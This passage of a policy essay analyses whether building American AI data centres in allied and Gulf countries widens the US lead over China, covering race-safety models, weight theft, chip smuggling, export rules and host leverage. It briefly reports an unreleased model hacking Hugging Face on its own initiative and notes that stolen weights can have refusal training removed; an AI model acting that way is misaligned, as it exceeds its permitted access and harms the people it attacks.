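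China also has more compute than its factories could have supplied, probably mostly because of foreign chips. In 2025 its clusters had about a fifth of the performance of America's. According to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, Chinese officials publicly say they have no interest in American chips, but analysts there privately admit that China's AI firms would suffer greatly without access to them, either in China or in data centres elsewhere in Asia. American decisions about exports could therefore matter more than where American companies build. The council estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats the two policies as complementary, since export controls limit China's compute and partnerships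 abroad increase America's.

Electricity is China's strength. The country generated a third as much as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. It added roughly 445 GW of generating capacity in the first eleven months of 2025, about seven times what the United States was expected to add in the whole year. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, presents this cheap power as a counterweight to American chip controls.

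China's plentiful electricity only partly makes up for its shortage of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that China already has enough power and land for every chip it could plausibly make. A country with 5 units of chips and enough power for 50 gains nothing by doubling its power. The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that cheap energy can still make up for inefficient chips. A chip that needs four times the electricity for the same work is competitive, at least for inference, if electricity costs less than a quarter as much. But chips cost a data centre far more than electricity does, so China would also need its chips to be cheap and plentiful. If its factories could produce such chips, its electricity supply would become a serious advantage. Fedasiuk thinks they will be making advanced chips in volume within five or six years.

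The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a second-hand survey of public reporting, gives two measures of the gap between models. One comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model scored 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. Heffernan reports the gap as 2.7 per cent, but percentages mean little on this scale.

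The lead can also be measured in time. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the American lead at about six and a half months. It calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Popularity also doesn't always match capability. An assessment by the American and British governments found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, well behind the newest American models at cyber tasks.

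These figures allow a rough estimate of how much allied sites could add to the lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each adds a little over three months. Going from 80 units to 100 is an increase of a quarter, or about a third of a doubling, which adds one month. If distillation then erases half of that gain, two weeks remain. This assumes that all the extra chips are used for training, and the gain is smaller if only some are.

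The lead also doesn't grow if the extra capacity stays at a quarter every year; it remains two weeks longer than it would otherwise be. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so a follower with fewer chips eventually reaches that level too.

There are two reasons to think this understates the value of allied sites. First, a small lead could compound if AI systems take over much of the work of AI research. Egan expects such a self-reinforcing cycle, and Fedasiuk thinks the large clusters companies are now building may be enough to produce another tenfold improvement by automating research. Second, capacity matters for running models as well as training them. A country with a quarter more chips can run a quarter more copies of the same model, whatever the gap between its best model and China's. *China becomes a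 scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports testimony to Congress by the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, who thinks the long-run winner will be whoever turns AI into the broadest economic and social gains. On that view, allied sites are worth more than two weeks of lead, though the benefit comes from running models for ordinary users and takes years to arrive.

Democracies are thus more likely to keep a lasting lead in compute than in model quality. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) forecast that China would remain at least a close second in AI despite its chip shortage, and nothing since suggests that it has fallen further behind.

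### What a lead does to safety

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a tighter race will put more pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety, and that a clear lead would relieve that pressure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

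Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up gets 1 − e when that happens. Overtaking pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore be as careful as Δ/e before the runner-up is tempted to gamble, and this is the level it chooses. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

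| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |

In the first two rows, a bigger lead with the same enmity makes the leader safer, which supports Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But a growing lead makes the leader safer only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

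Allied sites might not pass that test. If today's lead of six and a half months counts as 0.2, another two weeks raises it to about 0.216. With enmity at 0.5, safety rises from 0.40 to 0.43, but an increase in enmity to 0.54 would cancel the gain. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's, which here means how much China would dislike an American success. A coalition that describes its purpose as beating authoritarian states could easily raise China's enmity by more than 8 per cent, while one that offered China a share of the benefits might lower it. Nobody knows how to measure enmity on this scale, so the calculation shows only that a small increase could cancel the gain.

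In the model, the leader's safety level also depends on its lead over the runner-up, whoever that is. Today the closest rival of a leading American developer is usually another American developer. If the leader is 0.3 ahead of the best Chinese team but only 0.05 ahead of the next American one, and enmity between all teams is 0.5, its safety level is 0.1, not 0.6. Allied sites open to all the American companies would not widen the gap between those companies. Rivals in the same country may feel less enmity, and their government can make rules for all of them, but neither benefit comes from a lead over China.

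Much depends on what the teams know about capabilities. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level and being ahead makes no difference. If each knows only its own, the winner's safety level depends on its capability, not the size of its lead. More knowledge often raises the chance of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, it rises from 50 per cent when neither team knows either capability to 67 per cent when both teams know both. The real situation is somewhere in between, since China can count American data centres from satellite images but can't easily see what the newest models can do.

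There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses about the size of the risk and players' attitudes to it. In an exploratory analysis, they found that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so or when they were behind, and less often when they were ahead.

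This weakly supports the idea that a lead makes people more careful. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). It applied to players who had been choosing Safe, while the estimates for those who had just chosen Unsafe point slightly the other way, so players who got ahead by taking risks did not then become more careful. Players also risked only their own payoffs, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

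Even if a bigger lead would make American developers more careful, it would also put Chinese developers further behind and make them less careful. Armstrong and colleagues can ignore the effect on the developers who are behind because in their model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a Chinese system that comes second can also cause one, a bigger American lead could raise or lower the overall risk of disaster.

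Their runner-up also has only two choices, to gamble or to accept defeat. In Fearon's model it can also attack, so a lead that gives Washington time to be careful can lead Beijing to attack before it is too late. Widening the lead slowly and keeping China's expected losses small would reduce that danger, but both make the lead less attractive to the people who want it most.

### Spending the lead on speed

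A developer with a lead can use the time to test its models or to get further ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives reasons to expect the second. Technology companies have used the race with China to argue for lighter regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The United States was ahead throughout that period. If the companies did not think a large advantage in chips gave them time to spare, they probably won't think a slightly larger one does. Being ahead has not prevented accidents either. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own initiative.

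Supporters can reply that slowing down is politically possible only for a country that is ahead. There are some signs of this. In 2026, about 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter calling for a slower pace. Fedasiuk contrasts the letter with the usual warning that slowing down would give China the lead. The Hindustan Times article predicts that American politicians who restrain their own developers will also try to slow Chinese ones, so that nobody can accuse them of letting China win by default. They could do that by cutting off chips and chipmaking tools, without building new data centres abroad.

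A lead could also protect a country against a rival's cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that would all be safer at a slower pace. If the agreed pace is a fraction g of full speed and it takes a time L to notice that a rival has returned to full speed, the rival gains a head start of L × (1 − g). At 60 per cent of full speed and with ten months to detection, that is four months. Between equals, this can be enough to break the agreement, and in the model racing remains an equilibrium whenever there is any delay in detection. A country that started six and a half months ahead would still be ahead after a rival gained four months by cheating, so it could risk slowing down first, whereas a country with a one-month lead could not.

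This seems to me the best argument for a lead, but it supports a lead of a certain size, and allied sites add only two weeks to it. Cutting the time to detection from ten months to five would save two months, about four times as much.

### Hosts that are not democracies

Several of the places that can build data centres fastest are not democracies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that Gulf governments have uncomfortably close ties to China and want AI for surveillance and social control. They also argue that authoritarian states are more likely to cause AI disasters because officials hide bad news and suppress dissent, as they did before Chernobyl. If they are right, putting a large part of democracies' AI capacity in Abu Dhabi is an odd way to protect their lead.

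Egan proposes that the United States and its closest allies keep the training of the most advanced models to themselves, with Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact, helping to get round American bottlenecks. Other countries would get less powerful compute, and the Gulf states would accept safeguards that stop them from overtaking the United States. But Britain, which Egan trusts more with frontier training than the UAE, needs about a year longer to get a site running. A company in a hurry will want to train in the Gulf, and a rule against it would have to withstand that pressure.

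Fedasiuk argues instead that these countries will buy chips from someone. He compares the choice to the spread of Huawei's 5G equipment, which he says gave Chinese intelligence enormous opportunities to collect information. On his view, an American-run site in the Gulf is better than a Chinese-run one, even if the host is a monarchy. This is a reasonable argument for American influence, but no longer an argument for democracy.

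A data centre in an allied democracy can also have an authoritarian investor. France and the UAE, for example, are planning one worth more than $30 billion with money from the Emirati fund MGX. India is a democracy but has no defence treaty with Washington, and the coalition described by Phillips-Robins and colleagues would need India's electricity to pull well ahead of China. A lead for "the democracies" could therefore mean a lead for treaty allies, for elected governments or for anyone who runs American chips. Most of the sites that would add capacity soonest fall in the last group.

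## Theft, diversion and rival access

A US data centre abroad does little for the US lead if China obtains what it holds. China could copy the model weights stored there, acquire the chips, or rent the chips in place. These routes differ in what China gains, how long it keeps the gain, and how much building abroad adds to the risk.

### Copying the weights

Weights are files, so a thief can copy them without the owner losing them or even noticing. China would keep the copy for good, but its value would fall as newer models came out. If the American lead is six and a half months, stealing the best American model would close the whole gap immediately, but the next American release would reopen it. China would also need scarce chips to run the model, and would not learn from the weights alone how to train a better one. But a thief with the weights can remove the training that makes a model refuse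 dangerous requests.

China can learn a lot from American models without breaking into a data centre. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. Egan reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how, which it could have got by distillation or from conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Neither route depends on where the chips are. Insiders can also steal from American sites. In 2024, prosecutors charged a Google engineer in California with taking trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese firms.

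Building abroad adds to these risks. Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told Transformer in 2024 that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure overseas. Konstantin Pilz, who led the supercomputer study, said one reason is that American intelligence agencies can do less abroad to investigate and prevent theft. The operator also has to hire local staff, and the host country's intelligence service is well placed to recruit or pressure them.

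Brookings warns that host governments may be able to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and that even close allies' laws do not always suit American interests. In early 2025, for example, Britain reportedly issued a secret order for access to Apple customers' encrypted cloud data. A similar order for model weights would give the weights to the British government, so China would gain only if it then stole them from Britain.

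Nobody quoted here quantifies the extra risk of theft, but even a small increase would matter. The extra chips in the earlier example added about two weeks to the lead, while the theft of the best model would cut it by six and a half months, about 13 times as much. A foreign site that holds the best model's weights therefore shortens the expected lead if it raises the chance of theft by more than about 8 percentage points. If China could get only half the value from a stolen model because it lacked the chips to run it widely, the threshold would be about 15 points. Theft from a site that runs only older models would shorten the lead much less.

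### Moving the chips

Diverted chips give China computing power for as long as they work, but they matter less over time. Leading systems double in performance every nine months, so a fixed stock of chips loses three-quarters of its performance relative to them in eighteen months.

The best-known estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). It puts the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. For comparison, xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 chips in early 2025. The range is so wide because smuggling is hidden, and the median should be read as a rough estimate.

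Suspicion of diversion falls mostly on countries that are not close US allies. As Washington tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese customers used some of these chips over the internet, and others probably went on to China, but import figures cannot show how many fell into each group. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, now lists these four countries and Brazil as posing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Thailand has a defence treaty with the United States, and on paper so does Brazil, but neither is as close an ally as Japan or Britain.

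Chips can also reach China from the United States itself. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling, in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

A large American-run cluster is an unlikely source of smuggled chips. Smugglers can more easily divert chips through traders and shell companies before anyone installs them, and an operator that earns money from every chip would notice if a thousand went missing. Brookings also points out that a standalone Nvidia H100 is small enough to smuggle, while the larger Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. Nvidia sells its newer chips in racks of 72, which are presumably harder to move unnoticed.

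A chip's location could also be checked remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer without copying the secret key inside. The check would show that a chip had left Malaysia, but not who had used it there. American rules currently rely on customer checks and exporters' reports instead.

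### Renting the chips

A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad can train a model on them and download the result. The operator can cut off access at any time, but the developer keeps any model it has already downloaded. Pilz also pointed out that a company in the host country could train a model itself and send it to China.

The law on renting advanced chips was unclear for years. A 2023 rule restricted their export "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not specify whether this covered chips that such a company only rented. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. Chinese companies therefore seemed free to rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy.

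BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's peak speed. One H100 counts for 15,832 units, so 758 of them exceed the limit. At Colossus's ratio of chips to power, they would need a little over one megawatt.

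The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator won't disclose this, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

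The rule does not cover chips inside the United States. A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s would trigger the licence requirement in Finland but not in Texas. For rented computing power, moving a site abroad therefore brings it under stricter American rules, even if Washington finds them harder to enforce there.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it, because BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access and Congress has not passed that bill. The limit also applies separately to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be enough to run models for customers but awkward for one large training run.

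### What replaced the diffusion framework

The Biden administration had planned a much broader system. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers, capped exports of computing power to most of them and put the weights of the most advanced models under export control. An American company with the widest permission would have had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States, and could have put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group of closest allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

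According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control on model weights disappeared with it, as did a programme that gave foreign data centres easier access to chips if they met security standards in advance. American export rules now cover who may rent chips abroad in much more detail than how to guard the models that run on them. An American company that moves its best weights to an overseas site largely decides for itself how to protect them, unless an individual licence or contract sets conditions.

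As of early December 2026, the rules on advanced AI chips are these:

| Where the chips are going | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Britain, Japan, Finland and other close allies | Not because of the location |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports monthly |
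| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for approved companies |
| About 40 countries on older lists, including Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Any foreign site that gives Chinese companies computing power above the limit | Yes, whoever runs the site |

Google can therefore equip its planned sites in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one if it gave Chinese companies there more than the permitted amount of computing power. The US government accepts American ownership as a safeguard against chip smuggling, but not against Chinese companies renting access to the chips.

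The Commerce Department's rule does not ban American chips in allied countries' data centres, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls good news for those data centres. Their operators still have to check their customers.

### The Emirati arrangements

Safeguards in the UAE began with promises between companies. When Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, American officials worried about the Emirati company's links with China. G42 said it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and would not do business with any company on the American export-control list. The US–UAE agreement of May 2025 was much larger, but two months later Egan wrote that its security measures were still being developed.

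In July 2026 the Commerce Department went further than in any earlier approval by moving the UAE into a group of countries that includes America's closest export-control partners and letting G42 and its cloud company Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that this permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the two have become American companies or won renewal. Nobody seems sure what becoming an American company would involve. Export-control experts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a condition and could not say how it served national security.

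The department's published reasons for the rule are reasons to reward a partner, and they do little to settle whether the chips are safe. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Emirati help against Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Under the rule, the department also promises to "favorably review" applications from the Emirati fund MGX, which paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the risks to national security (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026).

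Control by an American operator is probably a better safeguard than a general promise. OpenAI and Oracle are to run Stargate UAE, so they can decide who gets an account, keep the encryption keys and check the logs. That should stop an Emirati firm from secretly reselling computing time to a Chinese one. American operation offers less protection against a technician with access to the machines, and none at sites that G42 runs itself with chips it has bought under the July rule.

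### Whether leaks calm the rivalry

Leaks might make a preventive attack less likely, because China has less to fear from waiting if it can keep up by stealing. The cruder model from earlier, in which a rival attacks if it would lose more by waiting than an attack would cost, gives this argument some support. With the stakes at 100 and a low cost of attack, 15, leaks change the rival's chances of prevailing now (p1) and later (p2) like this:

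| Case | p1 | p2 | Loss from waiting | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 | Yes |
| Stolen weights help it keep up | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 | No |
| Stolen weights also help it attack now | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | Yes |
| The next American model restores the lead | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 | Yes |

The calming effect of theft and diversion is fragile. A stolen model with strong hacking skills might help China attack as much as it helps China keep up. Unless China can steal every new model, its fear of falling behind will return with the next release. Diverted chips would help for longer, but they would matter less as American clusters grow.

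Leaks look worse for arms-race stability. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader knows that a leak has cut its lead from 0.2 to 0.1, its safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If the leader doesn't know about the leak, it keeps its safety level at 0.4, and the runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70 per cent, which is still higher than with no leak.

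Secrecy also makes bargaining harder because it creates the private information that Fearon blamed for some wars. If China has secretly stolen a model, the United States will overestimate its advantage and may demand more than China is willing to give. China could correct the mistake by revealing the theft, but the United States would then fix the weakness that made the theft possible.

Smuggled chips are the biggest problem for credible commitments. If the median estimate is right, China obtained 140,000 chips in 2024 alone that appear in no official export record. If the United States and China agreed to cap their computing power, American negotiators would have to allow for these chips without knowing where they were or whether they still worked. Rented chips are much easier to deal with because they are in a known building, where the operator can count them and switch them off.

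The argument for narrowing the gap therefore mostly supports open sharing. BIS has said it will consider licences for Chinese access case by case, so Washington could let Chinese companies rent a known amount of computing power at an allied site. That would narrow the gap with both sides' knowledge, but it would only partly reassure China, because Washington could withdraw the licence in a crisis.

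### Britain, Japan and the Gulf

The choice of host country matters most for protecting model weights. Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States through the Five Eyes network, so the two could investigate a theft together. Japan is outside the network, and cooperation would probably be slower, but it has strong reasons to keep Chinese intelligence out. Gulf governments have closer ties with China. About nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, so vetting staff means checking records in many other countries, some of them unfriendly to the United States.

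The UAE has a strong motive to prevent leaks, because it could lose its supply of chips. But that threat only deters leaks that Washington can detect and trace to the Emirati government, and Washington may be unable to do either if a single employee steals model weights.

The contrast between Abu Dhabi and Britain or Japan is smaller for chip diversion and the renting of computing power. A thousand chips would be as hard to remove unnoticed from an Oracle-run hall in Abu Dhabi as from one in Osaka, and the same limit on Chinese renters applies in both places. The main difference is whether American officials can trust the information they receive about customers. Britain and Japan have company registers and courts that make false ownership claims easier to expose, while in Abu Dhabi exposing them would depend largely on the American operator.

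A company could keep its newest models in Britain or Japan and run older ones in the Gulf, but a British site takes about a year longer than an Emirati one to start running. If the extra chips would add two weeks of lead, waiting for the British site means going without those two weeks for a year. On the same rough figures as before, the wait is worthwhile if theft of the best model would be at least 8 percentage points more likely at the Emirati site than at the British one.

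## Leverage for host states

The forum questioner's first reason for expecting stability was that sites abroad would give other countries leverage over the United States, which would make deals to share the benefits of AI more likely. This reasoning holds only if a country gains bargaining power when an American company builds on its land, uses that power to get a share of what AI produces, and the sharing then calms the rivalry between the United States and China. Some sites do give their hosts bargaining power, but hosts have won little with it so far, and a deal that satisfies Finland or Japan need not reassure China.

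### Why the bargain changes after construction

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how mining and oil companies lost power to the countries they worked in. A government that had copper but no money to mine it had to offer a foreign company generous terms. Once the company had built the mine, it could not move it, and local officials had learned how the business worked. The government could then raise taxes or demand a share of the mine, and the company usually did better by giving in than by leaving. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. In Chile, for example, the government bought majority stakes in the largest American-owned copper mines in the late 1960s and nationalised them in 1971.

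A company that builds a data centre abroad sinks capital in the host state's territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily tax, inspect and negotiate with a company that has done so than with one serving it from another continent.

The table uses invented figures to show how the host's leverage changes over time. The site costs $4 billion, of which $3 billion is computing equipment. Each set of equipment earns $6 billion, net of running costs, before it goes out of date.

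| Stage | Still to earn | What the owner keeps by leaving | The most the host can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $6bn | $4bn | $2bn |
| Just after opening, if the chips must stay | $6bn | $0 | $6bn |
| Just after opening, if the owner can remove and resell the chips | $6bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| When the site needs new chips | $6bn | $3bn | $3bn |

The host's bargaining power triples when the site opens, then falls back because the owner has to decide whether to buy new chips. The owner of a copper mine has no similar later decision to bargain with. This may be why Stephen Kobrin, who tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing in 1987, did not find the built-in decline in owners' bargaining power that Vernon had seen in mining. A data centre is more like a factory whose machines wear out every few years than like a mine.

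The host also risks losing the investment. As the table shows, a company will not build if it expects the host to demand more than $2 billion after the data centre opens. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An investor that expects the other side to ask for better terms once it has invested will invest less or go elsewhere.

Some hosts can avoid the problem by bargaining before construction. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay reduces the value of a 100 MW site by $543 million. A country that can get the site running a year sooner than its competitors could therefore ask for almost that much in taxes or services, and the company would still choose it. Germany and South Korea, with waits of more than three years, cannot offer that speed.

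### What a closure would cost

A new 100 MW site at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, so a government that closed it for three months would cost the owner about $600 million in sales. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening the same site three months late would reduce its value by only $178 million. The delay costs less because a late site still sells most of its output eventually, while the chips in a closed site keep ageing without earning anything. The loss from closure would be less than $600 million if the owner could move its customers to spare chips elsewhere, and it would shrink each year as the chips aged.

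For the largest companies, $600 million is not much. America's biggest technology firms are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, more than a thousand times as much. At a one-gigawatt site, a three-month closure would cost about $6 billion, which any board would take seriously.

A host might also hurt companies and countries that have no infrastructure on its territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They think even a single-digit share would probably be enough to do real harm if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. In his March 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Anton Leicht makes the same comparison and imagines a group of countries switching off 10 per cent of the world's inference capacity. Leicht is also a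 fellow at Carnegie, so these are not two independent judgements.

The effect on prices depends on how easily customers can do without AI. If a 10 per cent price rise cuts demand by only 2 per cent, losing 5 per cent of supply will raise prices by about 25 per cent. If the same price rise cuts demand by 10 per cent, that loss of supply will raise prices by only about 5 per cent. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI.

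Buyers cannot stockpile computing time as they can oil, so they have no reserve to draw on when a host closes a site, which strengthens the host's threat. But world AI compute has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, and at that pace new chips replace a 5 per cent loss in about 16 days. Customers have probably already reserved much of that new supply, so they would still notice the loss, but as a delay of about two weeks. Closing a data centre also costs the host tax revenue it will never recover, whereas an oil exporter can sell a withheld barrel the following year.

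Few hosts will have even 1 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. If AI data centres use 100 GW worldwide in 2030, a one-gigawatt site in Australia or France will be 1 per cent of the total, and the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would be 5 per cent. On current plans, the host with the most leverage would be the United Arab Emirates, which is a US partner but not an ally. Allies could reach 5 or 10 per cent together, but they would have to agree on when to use their leverage, and they are now competing with each other to attract the same companies.

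### What the United States keeps

The United States can hurt the host too. It controls exports of the replacement chips a site will need, and American companies supply and update the models and often run the data centre. A government that seized a site would get a working data centre, but without updates its models would fall behind within months. By contrast, when Chile nationalised its copper mines, it could sell the copper without help from the companies that had dug them.

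The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in a 2019 article on weaponized interdependence. Global networks tend to run through a few central points. A state with legal authority over one of them can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Smaller countries depend on the network just as much but control no such point. Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records of international payments from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia.

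The United States used its power as the host of a data centre owned by SWIFT, a foreign company, but it also had great influence over the rest of the financial system. Most countries hosting American AI sites would control little beyond the building.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how far American companies' control of data centres extends outside the United States. It covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion, and records who operates each one. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool and checked the results by hand. Because few owners publish their number of chips, the study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power.

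| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of investment at 53 per cent, or about 49 per cent without Chinese companies operating in China. Almost all of that 49 per cent is American. Among projects with a known operator, American companies run about three-quarters by value. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf announcements, and cover ordinary data centres as well as AI sites.

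Richardson and colleagues then add the 54 per cent of world capacity that one industry estimate places inside the United States, and conclude that Washington may have some legal claim over 76 per cent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The host state also has a legal claim to any data centre on its territory, and its police are close enough to enforce it, so Washington's claim does not amount to control. But that claim does mean that an American operator facing conflicting orders from the two governments has a great deal to lose by disobeying Washington.

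Some allies have stronger leverage elsewhere in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could use this against Washington. ASML relies on American technology and staff, and Europe relies on the United States for defence, energy and cloud computing. In a dispute, each side could do the other serious damage. A data centre in Europe would give Europe another source of leverage, though a weaker one than ASML.

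### The disputes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Washington showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users. Anthropic had given its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to a small group of organisations so they could repair their systems first. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), this programme, Project Glasswing, started with 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and over 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name.

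On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply, and that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Four days later, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would also refuse the models to G7 allies.

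Americans got access back first. A fortnight after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American government bodies and Glasswing participants, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

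An American data centre in London or Tokyo would not have helped its host directly, because the order depended on users' nationality, not on where the chips were. The host could have retaliated by closing the site, but Anthropic or its landlord would have borne the loss, not the Commerce Department, which had cut off access. At $200 million a month, closing a 100 MW site for the 18 days the order lasted would have cost about $120 million.

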